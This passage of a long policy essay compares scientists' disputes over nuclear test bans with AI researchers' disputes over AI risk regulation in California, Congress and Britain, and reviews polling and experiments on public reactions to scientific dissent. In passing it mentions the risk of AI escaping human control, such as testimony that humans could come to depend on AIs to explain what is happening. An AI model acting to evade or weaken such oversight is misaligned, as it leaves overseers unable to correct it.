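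In the summer of 1995 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, which included several weapons designers, concluded that the country could keep high confidence in its arsenal without even very small nuclear tests. On August 11 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions of any size. He attached six safeguards, four of which closely resembled those of 1963, with stewardship replacing underground tests. In the other two, he promised better intelligence on foreign programs and said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his officials could no longer certify an important type of weapon.

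Critics called stewardship a bribe to the laboratories, and by the end of the decade it cost more than $4 billion a year. It gave people who might have opposed the treaty a strong incentive to accept it. But the laboratories also needed new tools to do what Clinton was asking, so their demands for them were not necessarily cynical. The bargain succeeded in one respect, since the directors supported the policy instead of telling the president that nothing could replace tests, as Agnew and Batzel had.

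### The Senate's rejection in 1999

The United States signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, but Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to bring it forward. All 45 Democratic senators asked him to act. In the autumn of 1999 the Republican leadership, which by then had enough votes to defeat the treaty, suddenly agreed to hold a vote within days. Helms called the committee's hearing on the treaty its final one, and Joseph Biden complained there that it had held no earlier ones.

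Helms and Biden then compared lists of supporters, according to Roll Call's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Helms cited four former directors of the CIA, two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs and six former secretaries of defense who opposed the treaty. Biden cited the current chairman of the Joint Chiefs, five former chairmen and 32 Nobel laureates who supported it. He was confident that in a "duel on who supports what", he had more prominent Americans on his side, "particularly scientists".

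In 1999, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories told senators considering the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that the weapons were safe and reliable and that the stockpile stewardship program would probably keep them so, but that they could not yet guarantee it. This was an honest forecast about an unfinished program. It also gave senators who disliked the treaty a reason to oppose it. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a few Republicans refused, and on October 13 the treaty failed by 48 votes to 51, with only four Republicans supporting it.

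The directors' doubts have not been borne out. Over the next quarter of a century, they and their successors regularly assessed the arsenal and never found that it needed a nuclear test. They fixed the problems they found using methods funded by the stewardship program.

### How much the disagreement mattered

Pro-development scientists are less to blame for delay than they first appear. They may have helped postpone the testing suspension of 1958, perhaps by as much as sixteen months, since the Soviet Union had offered in June 1957 to stop testing for two or three years with monitoring posts on its territory. But even that estimate overstates Teller's influence. The FAS newsletter noted at the time that the American government was also insisting that any suspension accompany a halt in making nuclear weapons material, a condition that had little to do with clean bombs.

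Khrushchev was the main reason the ban on atmospheric tests was delayed. Eisenhower offered one in April 1959, and Burr and Montford found that Khrushchev rejected a limited agreement out of hand until the late spring of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. Fulbright also thought that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had made Soviet scientists more confident in their weapons, and that the open quarrel with China gave Khrushchev a reason to seek agreement elsewhere. None of these causes involved American scientists changing their minds.

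It is harder to judge who was responsible for narrowing the test ban. In the spring of 1960, negotiators were close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on the small ones. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On May 1, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit meeting at which leaders might have settled both matters collapsed. The shootdown hurt the prospects for a comprehensive ban, but Teller and the other scientists who raised doubts about detecting small underground tests had already narrowed the treaty. Negotiators were discussing an exception for those tests only because of the new seismic data and the theory of decoupling.

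A rough calculation suggests how much the doubts may have mattered. The Geneva experts of 1958 expected 20 to 100 suspicious earthquakes a year worldwide at about five kilotons. If inspectors had visited 20 percent of them, the share that American negotiators later had in mind, they would have made:

0.2 × 20 = 4 to 0.2 × 100 = 20 visits a year

With the revised estimate of 1,500 suspicious earthquakes, they would have made 300 inspections. The American government never demanded close to that many, but the new figure made it very hard to accept the two or three that Khrushchev was willing to allow in the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford add that the data behind the estimate was so secret that nobody discovered the error for several years.

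Soviet secrecy was at least as important. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that Dulles had heard a related theory in 1958, that Soviet scientists had learned at Geneva how far behind they were and their government had then lost interest in a suspension. If either account is right, Khrushchev would have resisted inspectors even if every American physicist had agreed with Bethe. Kennedy would also have struggled to get a comprehensive treaty with three inspections a year through the Senate over the Joint Chiefs' opposition. The scientific dispute contributed to the narrower treaty of 1963, probably a good deal, but it would not have had that effect without Soviet secrecy.

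The end of the moratorium shows how much the debate had focused on the wrong danger. Opponents had warned for three years about hidden tests. In 1958 the Bethe panel had passed on an intelligence estimate that if Soviet leaders badly needed to test and might be caught, they would probably renounce the moratorium openly and blame the West. On September 1, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union openly resumed testing. Teller could fairly say that he had been right not to trust Soviet leaders, but better seismometers or more inspectors would not have prevented the resumption.

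The comprehensive test ban failed twice, for different reasons. In 1978 the laboratory directors gave President Carter, who supported a ban, a strong reason to retreat, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would probably have stopped him anyway. In 1999 party loyalty explains much more of the outcome. The treaty fell nearly twenty votes short in the Senate, and a more confident statement from the three laboratory directors probably would not have won over that many Republicans in a week.

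## How governments have responded to the split over AI

The first bill the AI scientists fought over was in California, where many of the leading companies are based. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. They would also have needed a way to turn those models off.

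Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li is a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures that helped start the current boom in neural networks. In a column for Fortune that August, she argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, and that the shutdown rule would discourage companies from releasing open models, which university researchers depend on. Her column was mostly about the bill's side effects and didn't depend on a position on extinction, so in Bloomfield's scheme she was disputing the remedy rather than the harm.

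Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the same month and cited Li as California's top AI scholar. Pelosi could have reached the same position without Li, because she represents San Francisco and the bill's other opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in Li's startup. The legislature still passed the bill by a wide margin, which left the decision to Governor Gavin Newsom.

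### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he named no researcher on either side and did not mention that researchers disagreed. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

He began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because small specialized models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a risky setting, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how their abilities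 are changing.

Newsom's complaint about risky settings is close to Ng's argument that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, so the skeptics may have influenced him without getting credit. His demand for evidence also resembles their objection that the danger is speculative, and at a conference earlier that month he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. But his point about small models only weakly supports a veto, because if small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is a broader law.

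On the same day, Newsom announced that Li would help lead an effort to develop better rules, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) called Li the "godmother of AI" and described the project as an extension of a partnership that began in 2023. So Newsom had ties to her institute at Stanford before he decided on the bill, and he chose one of the bill's best-known critics to work on its replacement. This fits the theory that leaders pick the experts who suit them, but it also fits the simpler explanation that he wanted a respected local scientist whom the companies would not ignore.

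### The narrower law

In their June 2025 report, Newsom's experts recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that governments protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outsiders be able to test models. In response to the demand for evidence, they counted careful forecasts as well as harms that had already happened, a standard that Hinton and Bengio could accept.

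Wiener turned several of these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Submit to the attorney general | Publish on the company's website |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn its models off | No such rule |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
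| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, sooner if lives are in danger |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits over harm or imminent threats | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes approved of the law. In a joint statement in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), they said that it moved toward the "trust but verify" principles of their report. Li had come to resemble Bloomfield's competitor entrepreneur.

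SB 53 also shows that Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was not the decisive one. The new law still applies only to very large models, with the same 10²⁶-operation threshold, and it reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. That leaves out even more of the small developers Newsom had worried about. But the new law reduced the burden on companies by dropping the shutdown rule, the audits and much of the liability.

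California therefore delayed the norm by a year and narrowed it considerably. The scientists' disagreement probably contributed, because Li gave politicians a respectable case against the first bill and then helped write the advice behind the second. We can't separate her influence from the companies', since the companies wanted much the same changes as she did.

### The developers ask for a way to slow down

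On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement whose website later listed 1,171 signatures. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

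The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In this respect it resembled Eisenhower's 1958 proposal for the Geneva experts' conference. The statement also doesn't mention extinction, so a researcher who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it.

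If Livermore's weapons designers had asked Eisenhower for help in slowing down, Teller would have had a much harder time opposing a test ban. The leading AI developers have now made roughly that request, though they have not stopped their own work. Their support gave the campaign to slow AI more technical authority, but it also made the warnings easier to dismiss as a business strategy.

The government's first step, early in August, was to introduce a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that the details were unclear and that people in the industry doubted it would have much force.

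### Coxon's warning and Trump's answer

Politicians paid much more attention to AI risk after September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares in the company to leave. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action.

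Two days after the resignation, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had concerns about human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered. He was worried about China, and said the United States led by about a year and would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

That weekend Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. On Monday Trump responded in a series of posts, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he compared it to climate change, which he also considers a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

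Trump does not appear to have quoted LeCun, who says he has no concerns about extinction, or Jordan, who calls superintelligence science fiction, in these remarks, although he could have. The best-known expert on his side that day was Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Trump telephoned Huang during a podcast recording, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed. Huang, whose position is closer to Strauss's than to Teller's, knows a great deal about AI hardware but has more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone.

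Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave similar reasons in more careful language. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". A few days later he suggested that the alarm was related to the approaching midterm elections. Neither claim depends on what AI might do to people, so members of Congress could accept or reject his argument about China whether they agreed with Hinton or LeCun about the danger.

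### Whom Congress heard

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. The speakers he announced were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak. No prominent skeptic was listed either, so the attending senators were likely to hear one side, as Eisenhower did when Lawrence and Teller told him about clean bombs.

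On September 30 a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research group. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He said people would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was happening. He asked for much more openness about incidents, and complained that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had only six days at OpenAI to investigate one incident.

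Kokotajlo also made an unusually concrete proposal for slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly spend about half their computing power on research and development. If they cut that to 10 percent, he said, they could use the rest to serve customers and study safety. Outsiders could then check whether progress had slowed. The proposal would do nothing about companies in China, the objection Trump and Johnson would presumably raise.

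The White House invited business leaders to a lunch on AI on September 29. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, describe a list of 31 people who had accepted, including the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic, several investors and senior officials. They name no academic AI researcher. Afterwards Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and allowed that it might eventually make sense to turn some of the steps into law. When reporters asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said it was "because they're outstanding people."

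In the nuclear debate, Eisenhower worried that his scientists could not agree and kept asking them for a common view. Trump does not appear to have asked for one on AI. Congress heard from scientists, but mostly from those who were already alarmed.

### Republicans against the companies and against Trump

In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), several Republican senators explained their doubts by pointing to the companies' motives. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he had seen a lot of "what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that they wanted regulations that would keep new competitors out. Rick Scott said businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor of Florida, and that it always meant they didn't want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products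 they could sell later.

Cruz's suspicion is reasonable in general, since a large company can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than a small one. It is less convincing for rules such as SB 53, which put most of the burden on companies with high revenue and exempt newcomers. It also doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his shares or why Hinton, who has left the industry, says much the same thing. Cruz thought the executives understood their own interests perfectly well, but Trump treated them as fools about those interests, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

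An official who can't judge a technical claim has some reason to consider who is making it. A Democrat who spoke to Solender anonymously used another shortcut, saying that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. That rule would protect Congress from many false alarms, but it would also lead members to dismiss any true warning about an extreme danger.

More than a dozen other Republicans disagreed with the president and told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said that anyone telling the president the risk was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. Senator John Kennedy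 of Louisiana worried that AI might become something like an independent species.

Tillis relied on the developers' experience, and Cramer on public opinion. Neither man's remark suggests that he had weighed Hinton's views against LeCun's. Politicians could discuss the summer's incidents without a theory of superintelligence.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had plenty of proposals by the autumn, and they differ greatly in how much they would restrict.

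| Proposal | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Developers must build in a way for people to shut AI systems down |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | A federal program to evaluate advanced AI |
| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz | A safety board with enforceable standards, which would get access to new models 45 days before release |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A legal duty of care for developers, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws |
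| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |

Only the last of these would adopt the norm in the Statement on Superintelligence. The others are compatible with LeCun's view that engineers can make AI safe, and he might welcome some of them, since he blames the summer's incidents on bad engineering. Congress could therefore act on most of what it was considering without settling the argument about extinction.

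The senators disagreed about other things. The draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would replace state laws with federal ones, a long-standing aim of Cruz and the Trump administration. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Commerce Committee's talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The companies had jointly asked for help in slowing down, but they were divided as soon as senators discussed an actual law.

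On September 29, the day of the White House lunch, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. But he said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

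As of early December, the laws that bind the most advanced developers still come from the states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July that will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Newsom's veto two years earlier stopped annual audits in California that would have begun in 2026.

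The Washington Sun reported in December that Congress was considering stricter controls on exports of AI chips as part of the annual defense bill. The controls are meant to slow China and do nothing to restrain American developers, so they fit Trump's view of the problem much better than Hinton's.

### Did the skeptics make a difference?

Scientists can influence officials who never cite them, though this influence is very hard to measure. LeCun, Ng and others have spent years telling journalists and investors that fear of extinction is silly. If every leading researcher had agreed with Hinton, Trump might have found it more embarrassing to talk about a hoax, and some of the senators who kept quiet might have spoken up.

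The order of events suggests that the influence in Washington was small. The administration had favored light regulation and stressed competition with China for about two years before Coxon resigned, so Trump was defending a policy he already had. He was also willing to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, so he didn't need a dispute among scientists to justify his AI policy. Scientists agree far more about climate change than about AI.

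Opponents of a test ban needed scientists more than opponents of AI regulation do. Strauss could not promise clean bombs or explain how the Soviet Union might hide a test unless physicists told him these things were possible. A politician needs no technical help to say that America must beat China. That argument still depends on technical claims, for example that a year's lead is worth having and that inspectors could not verify a treaty, but hardly anyone in Washington asked researchers to defend them.

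California was different because Newsom already accepted that the risk might be serious and had to decide what to do about it, so scientists who criticized the proposed remedy could influence him. Similarly, Carter wanted a nuclear test ban, and was more open to the laboratory directors' doubts than a president with no interest in a ban would have been. These cases suggest that dissenting scientists matter most to leaders who are inclined to act.

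### Expert reports that leave the dispute open

Other governments have tried to get advice that doesn't depend on which scientist a leader happens to know. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Some 30 countries nominated people to an advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

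The contributors describe where experts agree and the range of opinion where they don't, without trying to reach a single view. The 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to cause loss of control. Experts disagreed about the following several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it moderately likely and worth attention because the consequences could be so severe.

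The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and instead describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before there is much evidence, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait, AI may advance too quickly for them to protect people. Newsom had faced the same choice in 2024, when he asked for more empirical evidence while conceding that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

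This method makes it harder for a politician to claim that experts are unanimous, and it lets Bengio lead the work without requiring contributors to share his opinions. Skeptics may still distrust a report whose chairman campaigns for strict regulation. The range of opinion also doesn't show how many experts hold each position, so officials can't tell from the report whether a view is shared by half the field or only a few people.

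The United Nations has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer. The General Assembly asked the panel for an annual summary of the evidence that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. A panel this varied would find it very hard to agree on whether a ban is necessary. It can more easily agree on what studies have found and where researchers still differ, which is a more limited consensus than the one Haas had in mind.

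The American government did not back the second edition of the safety report in February 2026, as Bengio confirmed to Time. In the same month it voted against appointing the UN panel's members, but the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. Its diplomats said the panel was an overreach by the UN, an objection that did not depend on the members' views about AI risk.

### Britain's call for human control

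On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good purposes. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on the subject.

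Burnham and Trump could hear from the same divided scientists but reached nearly opposite conclusions, so the scientific split can't be the main reason for either conclusion. Their countries' interests probably explain more. The United States has most of the leading companies outside China and sees itself as winning a race. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind but is far from leading that race, so it would give up less in a general slowdown and would gain influence by writing the rules.

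The proposal avoids the scientific dispute fairly well. A government doesn't have to believe in the extinction risk to think that people should be able to overrule their machines, and LeCun's own design relies on limits that engineers set. It is harder to decide what counts as control. If a person approves every decision but understands it only through an AI's explanation, as Kokotajlo fears, a company could claim to follow the rule even though nobody was really in charge. The compact's independent checks might catch this if governments give the inspectors enough access.

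Burnham has also put off binding rules at home. In September, a parliamentary committee asked for a British AI bill, but he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States and China, the critical states for this norm, both belong to the G20, and Britain will need to persuade a president who thinks the danger is a hoax.

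## What the public makes of disagreement among scientists

Presidents and prime ministers can question scientists directly. Most voters learn about a scientific dispute from the news, often as a contest between two famous people, and have even less chance of finding out who is right. They may conclude that nobody knows and lose interest, or believe the scientist whose outlook is closest to their own. They may also pay little attention to the scientists because they already have firm opinions about Russia, China or new technology. The first reaction probably hurts a campaign for a limit most, because people who think nobody knows have little reason to demand anything.

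### Polls on nuclear tests

American pollsters asked about nuclear testing throughout the dispute over fallout. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared the results of 42 national polls and 18 state polls. The answers seem to swing wildly:

| Date | Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Gallup | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
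| March 1955 | National Opinion Research Center | Continue hydrogen bomb tests, or stop now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| May 1958 | Minnesota Poll | Carry out this year's Pacific tests, or cancel them? | 62% carry out, 24% cancel |
| March 1960 | Minnesota Poll | Start testing again this year? | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
| September 1961 | Minnesota Poll | Approve of resuming tests after the Soviet Union did? | 89% approve |
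| July 1963 | Harris | Favor a test-ban agreement with the Soviet Union? | 73% favor, 17% oppose |

Most of the swings disappear once we separate questions about stopping American tests from questions about an agreement that would also stop Soviet ones. In March 1955 the National Opinion Research Center asked both. Interviewers first asked whether the United States "should continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or should we stop them now". They then asked the 80 percent who wanted to continue whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to agree to stop. Of these people, 62 percent thought it would. Adding the 15 percent who wanted to stop anyway gives the total support for a mutual ban:

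15 + (0.62 × 80) ≈ 65 percent

A newspaper could therefore have reported truthfully that four-fifths of Americans wanted to keep testing, or that two-thirds would accept a ban.

The political scientist Eugene Rosi noticed the distinction in his 1965 study of these polls but still thought that opinion was volatile. Graham argues that it was fairly steady, with support averaging 63 percent for continued testing and 73 percent for a mutual ban. Graham is right about the distinction, but his averages leave out six questions with unusual wording or circumstances, and individual polls still typically differed from the average by more than ten points.

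Soviet actions explain some of the remaining changes in opinion. Graham found a majority against American testing in only one poll, the Minnesota poll of March 1960, when both countries had suspended their tests. By the middle of 1961 most people again favored testing, even before the Soviet Union resumed its tests. After it did, nearly everyone supported underground American tests. Slightly more people opposed atmospheric tests than favored them in November 1961, but a clear majority supported them by the following March.

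A week before negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, the pollster Louis Harris published the most detailed results of the period. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) also reported that 82 percent approved of Kennedy's 1961 decision to resume testing. Because the two figures add up to 155 percent, at least 55 percent must have held both opinions. The opinions were consistent because these people wanted both countries to stop testing, but wanted the United States to continue if the Soviet Union did.

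### What people knew about fallout

In the questions about testing that Graham reprints, pollsters never asked people whether they believed Teller or Pauling, so we have to infer the influence of the scientists' quarrel from what people knew and the reasons they gave.

In 1955 only 17 percent of the public could explain what fallout was. At the end of the decade, even after the televised debate between Teller and Pauling, many people had still not heard of fallout. In a program from the Boston television station WGBH, Earl Ubell, the science editor of the New York Herald Tribune, cited two surveys in which at least a third of Americans had never heard of it and only about 12 percent understood it even roughly. By late 1961, 56 percent could explain it. Graham calls this the largest increase in public knowledge of any nuclear issue he studied.

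As knowledge of fallout grew, opinion on testing barely changed. In April 1957, 52 percent told Gallup that fallout from the current tests was a real danger, yet most people still supported testing the following spring. In the Minnesota poll of May 1958, 44 percent of those who wanted to cancel the Pacific tests gave fallout as a reason, but they made up only about one-eighth of everyone with an opinion. In the Harris poll of 1963, 10 percent of the public favored a ban mainly to reduce fallout. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), describes "a full-blown fallout scare" across the nation, and many people were worried, but the worry seldom decided what they thought about testing.

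Distrust of the Soviet Union mattered more. In April 1957, 87 percent of Minnesotans thought the United States could not count on the Soviet Union to stop testing if America did. Nearly all the opponents of a ban in the Harris poll said the Russians would break it. Teller had been saying the same thing for years, but most Americans would have believed it without him.

Teller and his colleagues may have had more influence with the promise of clean bombs. In July 1957, a few weeks after they met Eisenhower, Gallup told people that, according to "some authorities", new bombs would produce less and less fallout, and asked whether this was a good argument for more tests. Forty-nine percent said it was. Sixty percent accepted another argument, that hydrogen bomb tests were necessary to develop nuclear power for peaceful uses, although engineers were already building nuclear power stations without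 them. People who had never thought about either question may have just agreed with the authorities Gallup mentioned, so the figures probably exaggerate how many people the laboratory scientists had persuaded. But they suggest that much of the public would accept a technical reason for testing if it seemed to come from experts.

Some scientists blamed reporters for the confusion. In the same WGBH program, the physicist Stanley Livingston said that newspapers had dwelt on scientists' early disagreements about fallout and missed how quickly better data resolved them. He thought the scientists' real differences were political. The presenter had found two Pittsburgh newspapers that covered the same government report on radioactive carbon, one with a headline calling the effect small and the other with a headline saying the carbon would kill 172 children a year. Time later placed Pauling at one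 extreme and Teller at the other, and quoted Teller calling the danger "grossly and improperly exaggerated". A reader would not have guessed that the two men's published estimates of genetic damage differed mainly because they assumed different doses.

### Experiments on scientific dissent

Polls can't show what would have happened if the scientists had agreed. Researchers can test whether dissent changes people's minds by telling randomly chosen groups different things about what scientists think. Most such experiments are about climate change and other environmental problems.

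In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied how much agreement among scientists they reported to Americans about an environmental problem. Even modest dissent reduced support for a policy to address the problem, whatever the respondents' social and economic background. This result should worry promoters of a limit, because a few dissenters may be enough to weaken their case.

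Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions about scientific agreement*, reported survey results showing that Americans who thought climate scientists disagreed were less likely to support action on climate change. McCright and two co-authors (2013) found the same link in a national survey from March 2012, but they also found that people's politics affected how much agreement they thought there was. Some respondents may therefore have opposed climate policy first and concluded afterwards that the scientists were divided.

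Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested whether believing that scientists agree about climate change leads people to accept it themselves. They told some of their 1,104 participants that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Those participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argued that belief in this agreement is a gateway, meaning that people who learn of the agreement become surer that climate change is real and more worried about it, and then more supportive of action.

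The early steps of the gateway model are much better established than the last one. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School reanalyzed the data in 2017 and argued that people who saw the message were not significantly more supportive of action than people who had not. Van der Linden and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans in 2019 and again reported small effects that passed through the earlier beliefs. Rode and co-authors (2021) explain that questioning the same people before and after the message tests the model directly, while comparing separate groups tests it only indirectly. But people questioned again just after reading "97 percent" may repeat the number without believing it.

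In 2024 Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a much larger test, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message made people's estimates of scientific agreement more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations. It changed their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by 0.05, and it did not directly increase their support for public action.

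So people readily update what they think scientists believe but hardly change what they want governments to do. Aklin and Urpelainen's larger effect may be more accurate for issues on which people have no settled opinion. Americans had argued about climate change for decades before most of these experiments, and many had adopted their party's view.

Opponents can also weaken the effect of a consensus without offering contrary evidence. In *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, Toby Bolsen and James Druckman tested a consensus message on 1,329 Americans in July 2014. Among Republicans who knew a lot about politics, party identity limited the message's effect. But a statement that politics had influenced the science weakened the message for nearly everyone, including Democrats. In another experiment, McCright and colleagues presented arguments for taking climate change seriously,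 sometimes with a passage denying the problem. The denial had more effect on conservatives than on moderates and liberals.

In September 2026, some senators said that AI companies were exaggerating the danger to keep out competitors. If Bolsen and Druckman are right, this accusation may have done more to reassure the public than LeCun's arguments about language models did. An accusation about motives is easier to understand, and it applies to everything the accused experts say.

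### Deciding who counts as an expert

In 2011, Kahan and two colleagues offered another explanation for why people who hear the same scientists form different opinions. They showed about 1,500 Americans brief profiles of fictional scientists, with photographs and impressive qualifications, and asked whether each was a trustworthy expert. Each scientist kept the same qualifications, but in some versions he had written that climate change posed a serious risk, and in others that it was too early to tell.

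Participants who valued equality and collective responsibility tended to accept the scientist as an expert when he warned about the climate, while those who valued individual freedom and established authority tended to accept him when he did not. The two groups differed by 54 to 72 percentage points. Both respected scientific opinion, but they disagreed about which scientists counted as experts. In the first group, 78 percent thought most expert scientists agreed that temperatures were rising, compared with 19 percent in the second.

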